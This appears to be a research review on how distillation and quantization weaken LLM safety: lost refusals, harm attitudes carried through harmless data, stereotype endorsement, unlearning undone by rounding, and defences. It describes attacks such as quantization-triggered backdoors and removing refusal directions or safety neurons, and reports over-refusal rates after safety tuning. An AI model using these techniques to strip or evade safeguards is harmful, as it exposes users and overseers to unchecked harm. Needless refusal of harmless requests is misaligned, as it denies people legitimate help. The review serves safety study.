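Budathoki and colleagues suggest training on plain text and then deploying the model with its chat template. This protection depends on the app using the template correctly. Without the template, the plain-trained Gemma complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation, and the plain-trained Qwen with 57.7%, up from 44.9%. Chimeraforge's comparison of Ollama and vLLM suggested that programs that run local models do not always apply the same template, so a student that looks safe in one may be less safe in another.

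### Training on a teacher's refusals

A student model can't learn to refuse from harmless data, so a developer might add harmful requests and the teacher's replies to them. In February 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, as the teacher. They trained three students on its replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the test prompts.

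| Student | Unsafe replies before (%) | After training on all replies (%) | After training on simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on all of the teacher's replies made none of the students safer. Llama's small increase in unsafe replies was not statistically significant, but the other two students' increases were, and both appeared again when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Updating all of Gemma's weights instead of a small added set gave almost the same result, 19.8%. In Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data, Qwen3-8B wrote fewer unusable replies than before but more unsafe ones.

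The researchers blame the teacher's more nuanced replies. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, meaning they discussed a sensitive subject while avoiding the harmful part. A capable model can do this safely, but a small student may learn to discuss the subject without learning to avoid the harmful part. Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, and roughly halved the number of unsafe replies from Gemma compared with training on the full dataset. This supports the explanation, but removing the borderline replies also shrank the dataset, so part of the improvement could come from less training. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, with or without the borderline replies.

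The researchers could not test whether probabilities, which carry more information than text, transmit refusals better, because o1-mini does not reveal them. But they cite an anonymous 2025 study, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, in which training on probabilities weakened safety about 50% more than training on text did.

### Attitudes that pass through harmless answers

A student can also pick up traits that are not mentioned in its training data. In subliminal learning (Cloud et al., *Nature*, 2026), a teacher with some preference or harmful tendency writes unrelated text, and a student trained on that text acquires the trait. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) reports that this had worked reliably mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model.

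In October 2026 Tang and Yen tested whether an attitude to harm could pass between model families through correct answers to ordinary questions. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, each ending in a choice between a practical goal and someone's welfare. One version learned to accept the harm and the other to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test in which a model acts as a manager facing such choices, the harm-accepting version avoided harm in 24.9% of cases, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%, and the unmodified model in 50.6%. All three were about equally good at general knowledge questions.

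The teachers then answered science and engineering questions. Tang and Yen discarded wrong answers, gave every student the same questions, and included no harmful requests or refusals. The students still moved towards their teacher's attitude. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 31.0% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 58.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28.1% and 51.5%. The effect was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and Granite showed little difference with that teacher.

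Refusal tests did not consistently reveal the change. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20.5% of HarmBench requests after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 21.0% after learning from the unmodified one. However, the teachers hardly differed on this test, with compliance rates between 4.5% and 5.5%. The experiment therefore shows that a student can pick up an attitude to harm from its teacher's harmless answers, but it did not properly test whether refusal behavior can transfer in the same way.

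Part of the signal lies in a small number of word choices. Tang and Yen looked for positions where the two teachers, given the same preceding text, would have written different next tokens. These made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss shrank the gap between Granite's two versions from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and Qwen's from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not noticeably shrink either gap. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the effect, so a developer could not rely on reading the data to spot the signal or on rewriting the data to remove it.

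On-policy distillation also transmitted the attitude, even though the student never saw the teacher's text. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of cases when the harm-accepting teacher scored its answers and in 35.8% when the harm-avoiding teacher did. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also suggests that the teacher's text is not essential. In that study, students learned to match the probabilities of teachers with harmful tendencies. Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned replies at similar rates whether the training text came from the teacher (18.6%) or from the student before training (19.8%).

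*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found one set-up that blocked a more obvious trait. The teacher had instructions to write only in Spanish, and its student picked up the habit in most set-ups, but not when it trained on its own text with a reverse KL loss:

L_reverse = Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives a Spanish word a probability of 50% and the student gives it 0.1%. The word contributes 0.5 × ln(500), or about 3.1, to the ordinary KL loss, but only about −0.006 to the reverse KL loss. The student also rarely generates the word, so the teacher rarely scores it.

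Tang and Yen also used a reverse KL loss, and their students still absorbed the teacher's attitude. The likely difference is that a preference about harm can come from small shifts among words the student already uses, without any new words, and those shifts do affect the loss.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-studied distilled models are six that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. They are small enough to run locally, and researchers still test them even though they are old now. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters and writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe, and used it in the last stage of the teacher's reinforcement learning.

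DeepSeek made the students, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples of the teacher's text. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the students and documented no safety training for them. Any refusals had to come from the samples or the starting models.

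In *COSMO-RL* (2025), the 70-billion-parameter student gave harmful replies to 21.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 62.0% of those in StrongREJECT. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues compared 32 open models and found that the R1 students were consistently less safe than the models DeepSeek had built them from.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1, the teacher, gave harmful replies to 30.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 13.5% for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. An 8B student that copied R1 perfectly would therefore have been less safe on this test than an ordinary chat model of the same size.

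Results were more mixed in Chinese-language tests. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the telecoms company China Unicom, compared all six students with chat models from the same families. On multiple-choice questions that tested whether models could recognize risky content, four students did worse than the chat models and two did better. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 81.9%, compared with 91.6% for its chat model. When the models wrote replies to risky questions, the share of harmful replies was lower for four of the students and higher for the other two, but only by a rise from zero to about 1%.

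These comparisons don't show exactly what distillation changed, because some of the chat models were probably not the students' starting points. Yamaguchi and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as starting points, but the China Unicom team compared the students with the chat versions of both. If DeepSeek began with a model that had no safety training, the student had no trained refusals to lose and may have gained some from the text R1 generated.

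Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, also compared distilled reasoning models with chat models and found a much larger difference. The safety score (100% minus the attack success rate) was 80% for the chat models and 20% for the distilled ones. But the distilled models were less willing to judge short moral questions, declining 32.0% of them under an ordinary prompt, up from 0.5%.

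The students do seem to have inherited something about how R1 refuses. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. For one request about identity theft, the model almost always complied if its reasoning began by treating the crime as its own problem to work out, and always refused if the reasoning began by noting that someone else was asking. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the same opening sentences to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the outcomes were broadly similar. Because the two students came from different model families, they may have learned the pattern from R1's text.

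*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on additional safe replies from R1 still produced harmful ones. Some of R1's reasoning did not identify a request as harmful, went back and forth before refusing, or included dangerous details, and the students learned from all of it. Separate safety training worked much better in *COSMO-RL*, where it reduced the 70-billion-parameter student's harmful replies to 0.5% on HarmBench and 0.2% on StrongREJECT. Such training can also make models refuse harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter student refused 36% and 41% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%.

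Distillation does not always produce a model with weak refusal. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from a much larger Qwen3 model and, as with the R1 students, did not train it with reinforcement learning, yet Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it tended to refuse more than they did. Qwen3-8B also differed in its teacher, its training data and its use of on-policy distillation, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

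### Anthropic's claim about missing safeguards

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and then, more cautiously, that they are "unlikely to retain" them.

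"Safeguards" can mean a model's own safety training or the protections around it. Classifiers, account bans and identity checks run on Anthropic's servers, so a student model can't learn them from Claude's text. The claim is true of these protections, but it is equally true of any downloaded model. A company that hosts its own model can also build its own protections. DeepSeek's R1 paper distinguishes the model's own safety from the external risk control system around its hosted service.

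Trained refusal is the only safeguard that distillation could in principle transmit, and the cautious wording fits the evidence on this point. Anthropic says the three companies mainly sought Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. Such data contain few refusals, and the experiments on harmless instructions suggest that training on them could weaken a student model's existing tendency to refuse.

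The evidence does not support the stronger wording. Anthropic published no safety tests of the resulting models and did not compare them with versions trained without Claude's output. The companies could also have done their own safety training, as DeepSeek did for R1. If one of their models complies with dangerous requests, the cause could be the distillation, weak safety training or both.

Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in the claim. The three companies compete with it, and it uses the same statement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. It acknowledges that distillation is legitimate and that leading AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Those smaller models can lose refusals in the same way, but their developers have the original safety data and can train them on it.

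## What damage do refusal tests miss?

A compressed model can refuse as many harmful requests as the original and still behave worse in other ways. In recent tests, some compressed models stopped correcting stereotypes, and others picked a stereotyped answer where the original had chosen "unknown". Quantization has also brought back text that researchers had trained models to forget. Refusal tests miss these changes because none of them involves a plainly harmful request.

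### Replies to a stereotype

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B at eight precision levels and Gemma-4-31B at six, from 16 bits per weight down to just over 2. A third model, Bonsai-27B, uses about one bit per weight. Prism ML made it by training Qwen3.6-27B further at that precision, rather than only rounding its weights.

In the main test, each build had to write five continuations for each of 160 articles that opened with a stereotype. One opening attacked parents who follow Cheondoism, a Korean religion, for putting their beliefs before their children. The 16-bit Qwen model wrote that this view overlooked the religion's humanist roots. Bonsai added that many of the children showed signs of social anxiety. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the first reply a rebuttal and the second an endorsement. A rebuttal was any reply that challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype.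 Google's Gemini also labelled the replies.

At 16 bits, Qwen rebutted the stereotype in 85.6% of its replies and Gemma in 63.4%, according to Claude's labels. The table shows the change from those rates for some of the compressed builds. Bonsai is compared with 16-bit Qwen.

| Build | Bits per weight | Change in rebuttals (points) | Change in endorsements (points) | Replies that only repeated the opening (%) |
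|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Q4 | 5.24 | +1.4 | +1.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, Q3 | 4.31 | 0.0 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, Q3 | 4.01 | +4.4 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, IQ2 | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen, IQ1_M | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemma, IQ2 | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | 0.1 |
| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | 5.6 |

Each build's rebuttal rate changed by less than 5 points down to 4 bits, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so it is unclear where the loss begins.

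### Endorsement or broken text?

A build can rebut fewer stereotypes because it has become worse at writing articles, without agreeing with more stereotypes. About 26 of every 100 replies from the 2.79-bit Qwen build repeated the opening and then stopped. Another 61 were rebuttals, which is 82% of the 74 replies that continued the article and close to the original's rate, so this build had mostly become worse at writing articles. The 2.27-bit build repeated the opening in more than half of its replies, and it also rebutted less often in the rest, by 19.7 percentage points.

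Bonsai and the 2.22-bit Gemma build still produced text, but they endorsed the stereotype more often. The evidence is strong for Bonsai, whose endorsements rose by 20.4 points by Claude's labels and 17.4 by Gemini's. It is weaker for the Gemma build, where the rise was 16.9 points by Claude's labels but only 5.0 by Gemini's. Nearly a quarter of the Gemma build's replies also reached the length limit, often because the text had started repeating.

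A model that repeats the prompt's words can also mislead a judge. Before Ferrara made a rule to count repeated openings separately, Claude had labelled 134 of them as endorsements, apparently because it mistook the prompt's words for the model's own. Gemini had labelled none as endorsements.

One person checked 80 of the replies and, after weighting, found endorsements in 14.8%, compared with Claude's 14.1%. But both judges counted too many rebuttals. Claude's rate was 76% and the person's was 47%. The sample included no replies from 16-bit models, so it cannot show whether the judges made this mistake equally often before and after compression. When Ferrara counted only the rebuttals on which both judges agreed, the low-bit builds still lost 12.5 to 44.4 points.

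### What the standard checks showed

Ferrara ran three short tests on five of the compressed builds: StrongREJECT for harmful requests, XSTest for over-refusal, and BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The 2.79-bit Qwen build passed all three, even though a quarter of its articles were repetitions. In the two low-bit builds that kept writing, some scores worsened noticeably, by 3 to 8 points. The paper's abstract gives that range for the checks in general, but the 2.27-bit Qwen build lost 20 points on BBQ.

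The checks therefore flagged the worst builds, but they did not measure the behaviour that had changed most. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of StrongREJECT requests, but it declined to continue prejudiced articles in only 2.9% of its replies, compared with 26.1% for the 16-bit Qwen model. Gemma's 2.22-bit build declined nearly as often as before, but its corrections became 24.5 points less common. Its BBQ score rose to 100% despite this, since picking the right option does not require a model to write a correction.

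Even a count of endorsements can miss a change. Ferrara's second open-ended test consisted of 320 requests for advice, stories and posts, each of which took a claim about a group for granted. Bonsai rebutted the claim 11.6 percentage points less often, but its endorsements rose by only 1.8 points. The larger increase was in replies that did what the user asked without affirming the claim, which rose from 25.7% to 33.9%. Letting Qwen reason before it replied lowered its endorsement rate on this test by 9.5 to 15.1 points, but lowered Gemma's by at most 1.8.

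In an August 2026 article, Ferrara reported that quantized models kept passing the safety checks but volunteered stereotypes in 24–27% of open answers across the compression levels. Results in the later paper suggest that compression is not the main reason for that rate. The uncompressed Qwen model already endorsed stereotypes in 27.1% of replies to the 320 requests by Gemini's labels and 29.5% by Claude's. The article also claimed that labels such as "3-bit" understate compression, but the paper's file measurements contradict this, since one "3-bit" build stores 4.31 bits per weight. The paper's numbers are the better guide because it documents each build and measurement.

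### Bias at each step of compression

Ferrara's models are too large for most phones. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three smaller models, with 3.8 to about 7 billion parameters, on 12,148 BBQ questions. Each question described two people without enough information to choose between them, so "unknown" was always the right answer. Every model answered every question five times at each of five precision levels.

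The first four columns of figures cover the questions that never drew a stereotyped answer at 16 bits, and show how many of them drew at least one after quantization.

| Model | 8-bit (%) | 6-bit (%) | 4-bit (%) | 3-bit (%) | Perplexity rise at 4 bits (%) | Perplexity rise at 3 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 21.1 | 10.5 | 83.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
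| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 27.5 |

Perplexity predicted bias poorly. Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity at 3 bits, yet it gave new stereotyped answers to more than twice as many questions as Qwen2.5-7B. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by less than 3% only for Mistral-7B, according to the paper's table, although the abstract gives that figure for all three models.

Some of these changes could be due to chance, because a question counted as newly biased if just one of five answers was stereotyped. Rath and Maliakkal do not report how often a second run of the 16-bit model would have produced such an answer. Chance is unlikely to explain the changes at 3 bits, where the published averages imply that newly biased questions got the stereotyped answer about nine times in ten. Other questions changed in the opposite direction, so the net effect was smaller. Across all three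 models, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

With groups of 64 weights, these 3-bit builds should use about 3.5 bits per weight, within the range Ferrara skipped. But they cannot show where a larger model would stop rebutting stereotypes. Qwen3.6-27B answered "unknown" to about 96% of Ferrara's BBQ questions at both 16 and 2.79 bits per weight.

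If "unknown" is the right answer to every question in a test, the test cannot detect a model that answers "unknown" too often. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) included questions whose text contained the answer. Of the 50 quantized builds it compared with their originals, 26 gave fewer biased answers, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when they should have named someone.

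The clearest case was SmolLM2-1.7B in an 8-bit format that rounds activations as well as weights. Its biased answers fell by 15.1 points, and its unjustified "unknown" answers rose by 16.0 points. Accuracy barely changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%. A developer who looked only at bias and accuracy would have concluded that quantization had made the model fairer. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. Paxton and colleagues tried five wordings, and the change in biased answers went in the same direction under all five in only 14 of the 50 builds.

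An overall score can also hide harm to particular groups. Hua and colleagues found that biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points across the quantized builds of Qwen2.5-14B, while biased answers about men rose by 7 points. In their tests, rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the bias scores, and the 4-bit methods changed 9–13%.

### Unlearning and rounding

Refusal is one way to stop a model from revealing something it learned in training. Another is unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge itself. Developers might use it for private data, copyrighted text or dangerous information. Retraining the model without that material would be more reliable, but it usually costs too much. Instead, they train the finished model a little further on a forget set, which holds the material to remove, and a retain set, which holds material to keep. Wang, Deng and colleagues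 (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, write the objective as

L = L_retain − λ · L_forget

Each loss is high when the model predicts that set badly. Minimizing L therefore makes the model worse at the forget set while keeping it good at the retain set, and λ sets the balance. Developers change the weights very little to avoid damaging the model's other abilities.

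Rounding can erase such small changes. In the earlier example of 4-bit quantization, with levels 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 became 0.2. If unlearning first lowers the weight to 0.231, it still becomes 0.2, as if no unlearning had taken place. At 8 bits, the levels are 1.5 / 255, or about 0.006, apart. The old weight then rounds to 0.235 and the new one to 0.229, so the change remains. *QUAIL* (2026) found that standard unlearning methods left more than 99.9% of weights with the same 4-bit value.

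Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, were the first to show the consequences in language models. In one experiment, they tried to make a model trained on the Harry Potter novels forget them. They gave it the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, then asked it questions about the books. They used related fan-written articles as the retain set. The table shows the results for one unlearning method, on a scale from 0 to 100.

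| Model | Recall of the novels' text | Answers about the novels | Answers about retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Original, 4-bit | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Trained without the novels, 16-bit | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| After unlearning, 16-bit | 13.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| After unlearning, 8-bit | 12.4 | 10.1 | 35.1 |
| After unlearning, 4-bit | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |

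At 4 bits, the unlearned model scored much like the 4-bit original on all three measures. Rounding had undone both the intended forgetting and the accidental damage to the retained material, as one would expect if it erased most of the weight changes. In a similar experiment with BBC news articles, AWQ and GPTQ restored about as much text as plain rounding did.

The paper's summary figures make the effect look larger than it was. Zhang and colleagues report that models kept an average of 21% of the material they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. For the method in the table, they give 13% and 89%, but the 13% is relative to the 16-bit original's score of 99.8 and the 89% is relative to the 4-bit original's score of 85.3. Measured against the 16-bit original both times, the increase is from 13% to 76%. The same calculation for all four methods that protect retained material,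 across both datasets, gives averages of about 23% and 62%.

Percentages are also misleading for the questions about the novels. A model that had never trained on the books scored 28.9, so by this measure it would have "kept" 49% of the original's knowledge. A second table in the paper gives the unlearned model's recall score before rounding as 23.8 instead of 13.0. The main finding still holds, since a jump to 75.6 is large from either starting point.

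### Making unlearning survive

Zhang and colleagues proposed a repair called SURE, which makes larger changes so that more of them survive rounding, but only in the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during training for the roughly 0.1% of weights that matter most for forgetting, and update only selected layers. The table compares 4-bit models that had to forget the BBC articles.

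| 4-bit model | Recall of the articles' text | Answers about the articles | Answers about retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| With SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| With Wang and colleagues' method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Trained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both repairs brought the model close to one that had never seen the articles, but the model also lost some of what it was supposed to keep. It lost less with Wang and colleagues' method than with SURE, but recalled slightly more of the text it was meant to forget. Wang and colleagues' method worked less well with AWQ: the recall score was 26.0, compared with 14.1 for ordinary unlearning before quantization.

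Some unlearning methods still work after 4-bit quantization, even though they weren't designed for it. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) quantized models made with seven unlearning methods. Recall of the novels rose from 0 to 71.3 with one of these methods, SimNPO, but stayed at 0.9 with their own method, MASC. MASC lowers the score of each forgotten token only until it is no longer clearly higher than the scores of the alternatives. It was less effective on the news articles, where the score for answering questions about the forgotten text rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Di Gennaro and colleagues also ran privacy tests, which compare an unlearned model with one that was never trained on the data, and concluded that current methods offer no dependable privacy guarantee.

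Most of this evidence concerns novels and news, which are convenient to test but not the main safety worry. *KUDA* (2026) also covers WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The paper's unlearned models scored about as low on that test at 8 and 4 bits as at 16, although 4-bit rounding made them somewhat less useful in general.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which draws on 150 unlearned models, found that 4-bit quantization brought knowledge back in some and destroyed more of it in others, so a developer has to test the quantized build. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes a check that needs no prompts and measures the share of edited weights that end up at a different level after rounding. Benchmarks such as *OpenUnlearning* (2025) and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) have also begun to use quantization to stress-test measures of forgetting. *Open-MMUnlearning*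 divides each measure's score after quantization by its score before.

All of these failures are accidental, but a model can also be made to fail deliberately. Egashira and colleagues (2024), whom Ferrara cites, showed that someone can prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves once quantized. It therefore matters who supplied a build and who supplied the model it was made from.

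## How can compression be made to preserve safety?

Developers can make refusals harder to break before they compress a model, protect important weights while they compress it, or retrain the compressed copy. All three approaches have reduced harmful replies in experiments. But the people who proposed each method ran most of the tests, on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and few of them checked whether the resulting model also refused more harmless requests. If a device has room for an 8-bit version, using one usually takes less work than any of these methods.

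### Training on noisy weights

Safety training can leave a model in a narrow valley, where the training loss is low for its exact weights but rises steeply if anything moves them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measure this with a robustness gap:

gap = average of f(θ + ρv) − f(θ)

Here f is the loss on safety data, θ is the weights, v is random Gaussian noise and ρ is the size of the noise. Suppose a single weight has a loss of k·x² at a distance x from its best value. With noise of size 0.2, the gap at the bottom of the valley is k × 0.04, which is 0.4 in a steep valley (k = 10) and 0.04 in a flat one (k = 1).

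Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss at the current weights. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, whether the valley is steep or flat. Zeroth-order training estimates the slope from trials instead. It adds random noise to the weights and measures the loss, then subtracts the same noise and measures again:

g = v · (f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)) / 2β

If β is 0.1 and the two losses are 1.2 and 1.0, the fraction is (1.2 − 1.0) / (2 × 0.1) = 1, and the update moves the weights a small step along −v. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss around the current weights, which favours regions where small weight changes barely raise the loss.

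Zeroth-order training is slow, so Liu and colleagues first gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then added noise to one layer at a time, or rounded it, to find the layers where this increased the loss most, and applied a few zeroth-order steps to those layers. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, averaged over the paper's three ways of counting.

| Llama-3-8B | 16-bit (%) | 4-bit weights (%) | 4-bit weights and activations (%) |
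|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 10.8 | 20.7 | 34.7 |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.6 | 10.3 | 23.8 |
| After zeroth-order steps as well | 6.8 | 8.8 | 19.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training, which accounted for 10.4 of the 11.9 points with 4-bit weights. The zeroth-order steps helped more when the activations were rounded too, and ten of them worked better than ten extra steps of ordinary training. Applying the steps only to the sensitive layers had mixed results. Applying them to the whole model gave a lower rate with 4-bit weights alone (6.9%) but a higher rate when the activations were also 4-bit (22.3%).

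The zeroth-order stage added 2.5 minutes to 19 minutes of ordinary training, used a third of the GPU memory and did not make the build larger. The 4-bit build's average score on 11 general tests fell from 65.3% to 62.2%, mostly because of the ordinary training. The main experiments do not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, so it may simply have become more likely to refuse everything. Liu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen2-7B.

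Gaussian noise is also an imperfect substitute for rounding, as Kaya's experiment showed, so a model that tolerates noise could still fail in a particular build.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

A small set of neurons can have a large influence on refusal. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko try to reduce this dependence by switching those neurons off during training:

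1. They run pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and mark the 1% of neurons in the MLP layers whose activations differ most. They set these to zero and repeat the search, for five rounds in all.
2. They restore the model, freeze the marked neurons and switch off the most important fifth.
3. They train the rest of the network with direct preference optimization, and switch off another fifth every 200 steps.
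4. After training, they switch all the marked neurons back on.

By the later stages, the model can refuse only through other neurons. The next table shows the results before and after this training. In the two columns for attacks on the weights or activations, 0 means the model gave no useful harmful information, and 1 is the worst possible result.

| Model | Safety neurons removed | Refusal direction removed | Disguised harmful requests fulfilled (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
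|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6 → 13.2 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3 → 17.8 | 5 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1 → 33.0 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8 → 27.2 | 3 → 1 |

The choice of neurons mattered. Gemma's score in the first column fell only to 0.52 with the same preference training but no neurons switched off. Switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50, and switching off all the marked neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38.

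The training set had only 1,000 safety pairs and 1,000 examples meant to preserve ordinary behaviour, but preference optimization needs a second, frozen copy of the model in memory. MMLU scores changed by −3.2 to +0.7 points. The over-refusal figures are probably too favourable, because the models were tested on 100 XSTest prompts after training on the other 150.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test quantized builds. Their attacks delete a few neurons, while rounding changes nearly every weight a little. If many neurons support refusal, their rounding errors might partly cancel out, but a consistent shift like the one Kaya measured could affect them all.

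### Keeping important weights at 16 bits

Compression software can also round some weights and leave others alone. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, choose which weights to keep with this score:

score = I_safe − β · I_general

Each I is a weight's squared gradient, averaged over 128 examples, and measures how strongly the loss on those examples responds to a change in the weight. The safety examples come from AdvBench and the general ones from a set of ordinary instructions. With β = 1, a weight with a gradient of 0.3 on the safety examples and 0.1 on the general ones scores 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. A second weight with gradients of 0.3 and 0.5 scores 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16. Both matter equally for safety, but the software is more likely to round the second.

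Al Hakim and colleagues add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and use AWQ to round the rest to 4 bits. This needs no retraining but uses a lot of memory. The weights average 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits each, before adding the scales and a record of which weights stay at 16 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters would need more than 11 GB, compared with 16 GB for the original and about 8 GB at 8 bits.

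They tested three models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in each language. A judge model labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (unintelligible or irrelevant). The table shows the share of safe replies.

| Model | Build | English (%) | Korean (%) | Arabic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 8-bit, LLM.int8() | 93.1 | 49.8 | 58.8 |
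| Gemma-7B | 4-bit AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ, protected | 92.5 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8-bit, LLM.int8() | 83.1 | 13.3 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, protected | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8-bit, LLM.int8() | 88.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
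| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ, protected | 88.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization harms safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English, but this is misleading for Llama. In Arabic, its 4-bit AWQ build gave fewer safe replies than the original but also fewer unsafe ones (11.1% compared with 21.4%). Invalid replies rose from 46.0% to 63.8%, so the model had mainly become worse at Arabic. The evidence for a loss of safety is better for Gemma, whose unsafe replies in Korean rose by 4.1 percentage points with AWQ and 5.7 with GPTQ.

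The protected Llama build keeps most of the original's weights unchanged and rounds the rest, so it should behave roughly like the original, but its share of safe replies in Arabic was almost three times as high. It may have written far fewer invalid replies, or something else in the set-up may have changed. The paper doesn't break down this build's replies by type, so the gain is weak evidence that protecting weights preserves safety.

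The English results are more modest and easier to believe. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests a model should decline, Gemma's attack success rate was 5.4% originally, 8.0% with AWQ and 6.6% with protection. All three protected models did at least as well as their originals on AlpacaEval, a test of general usefulness, but the study did not measure over-refusal.

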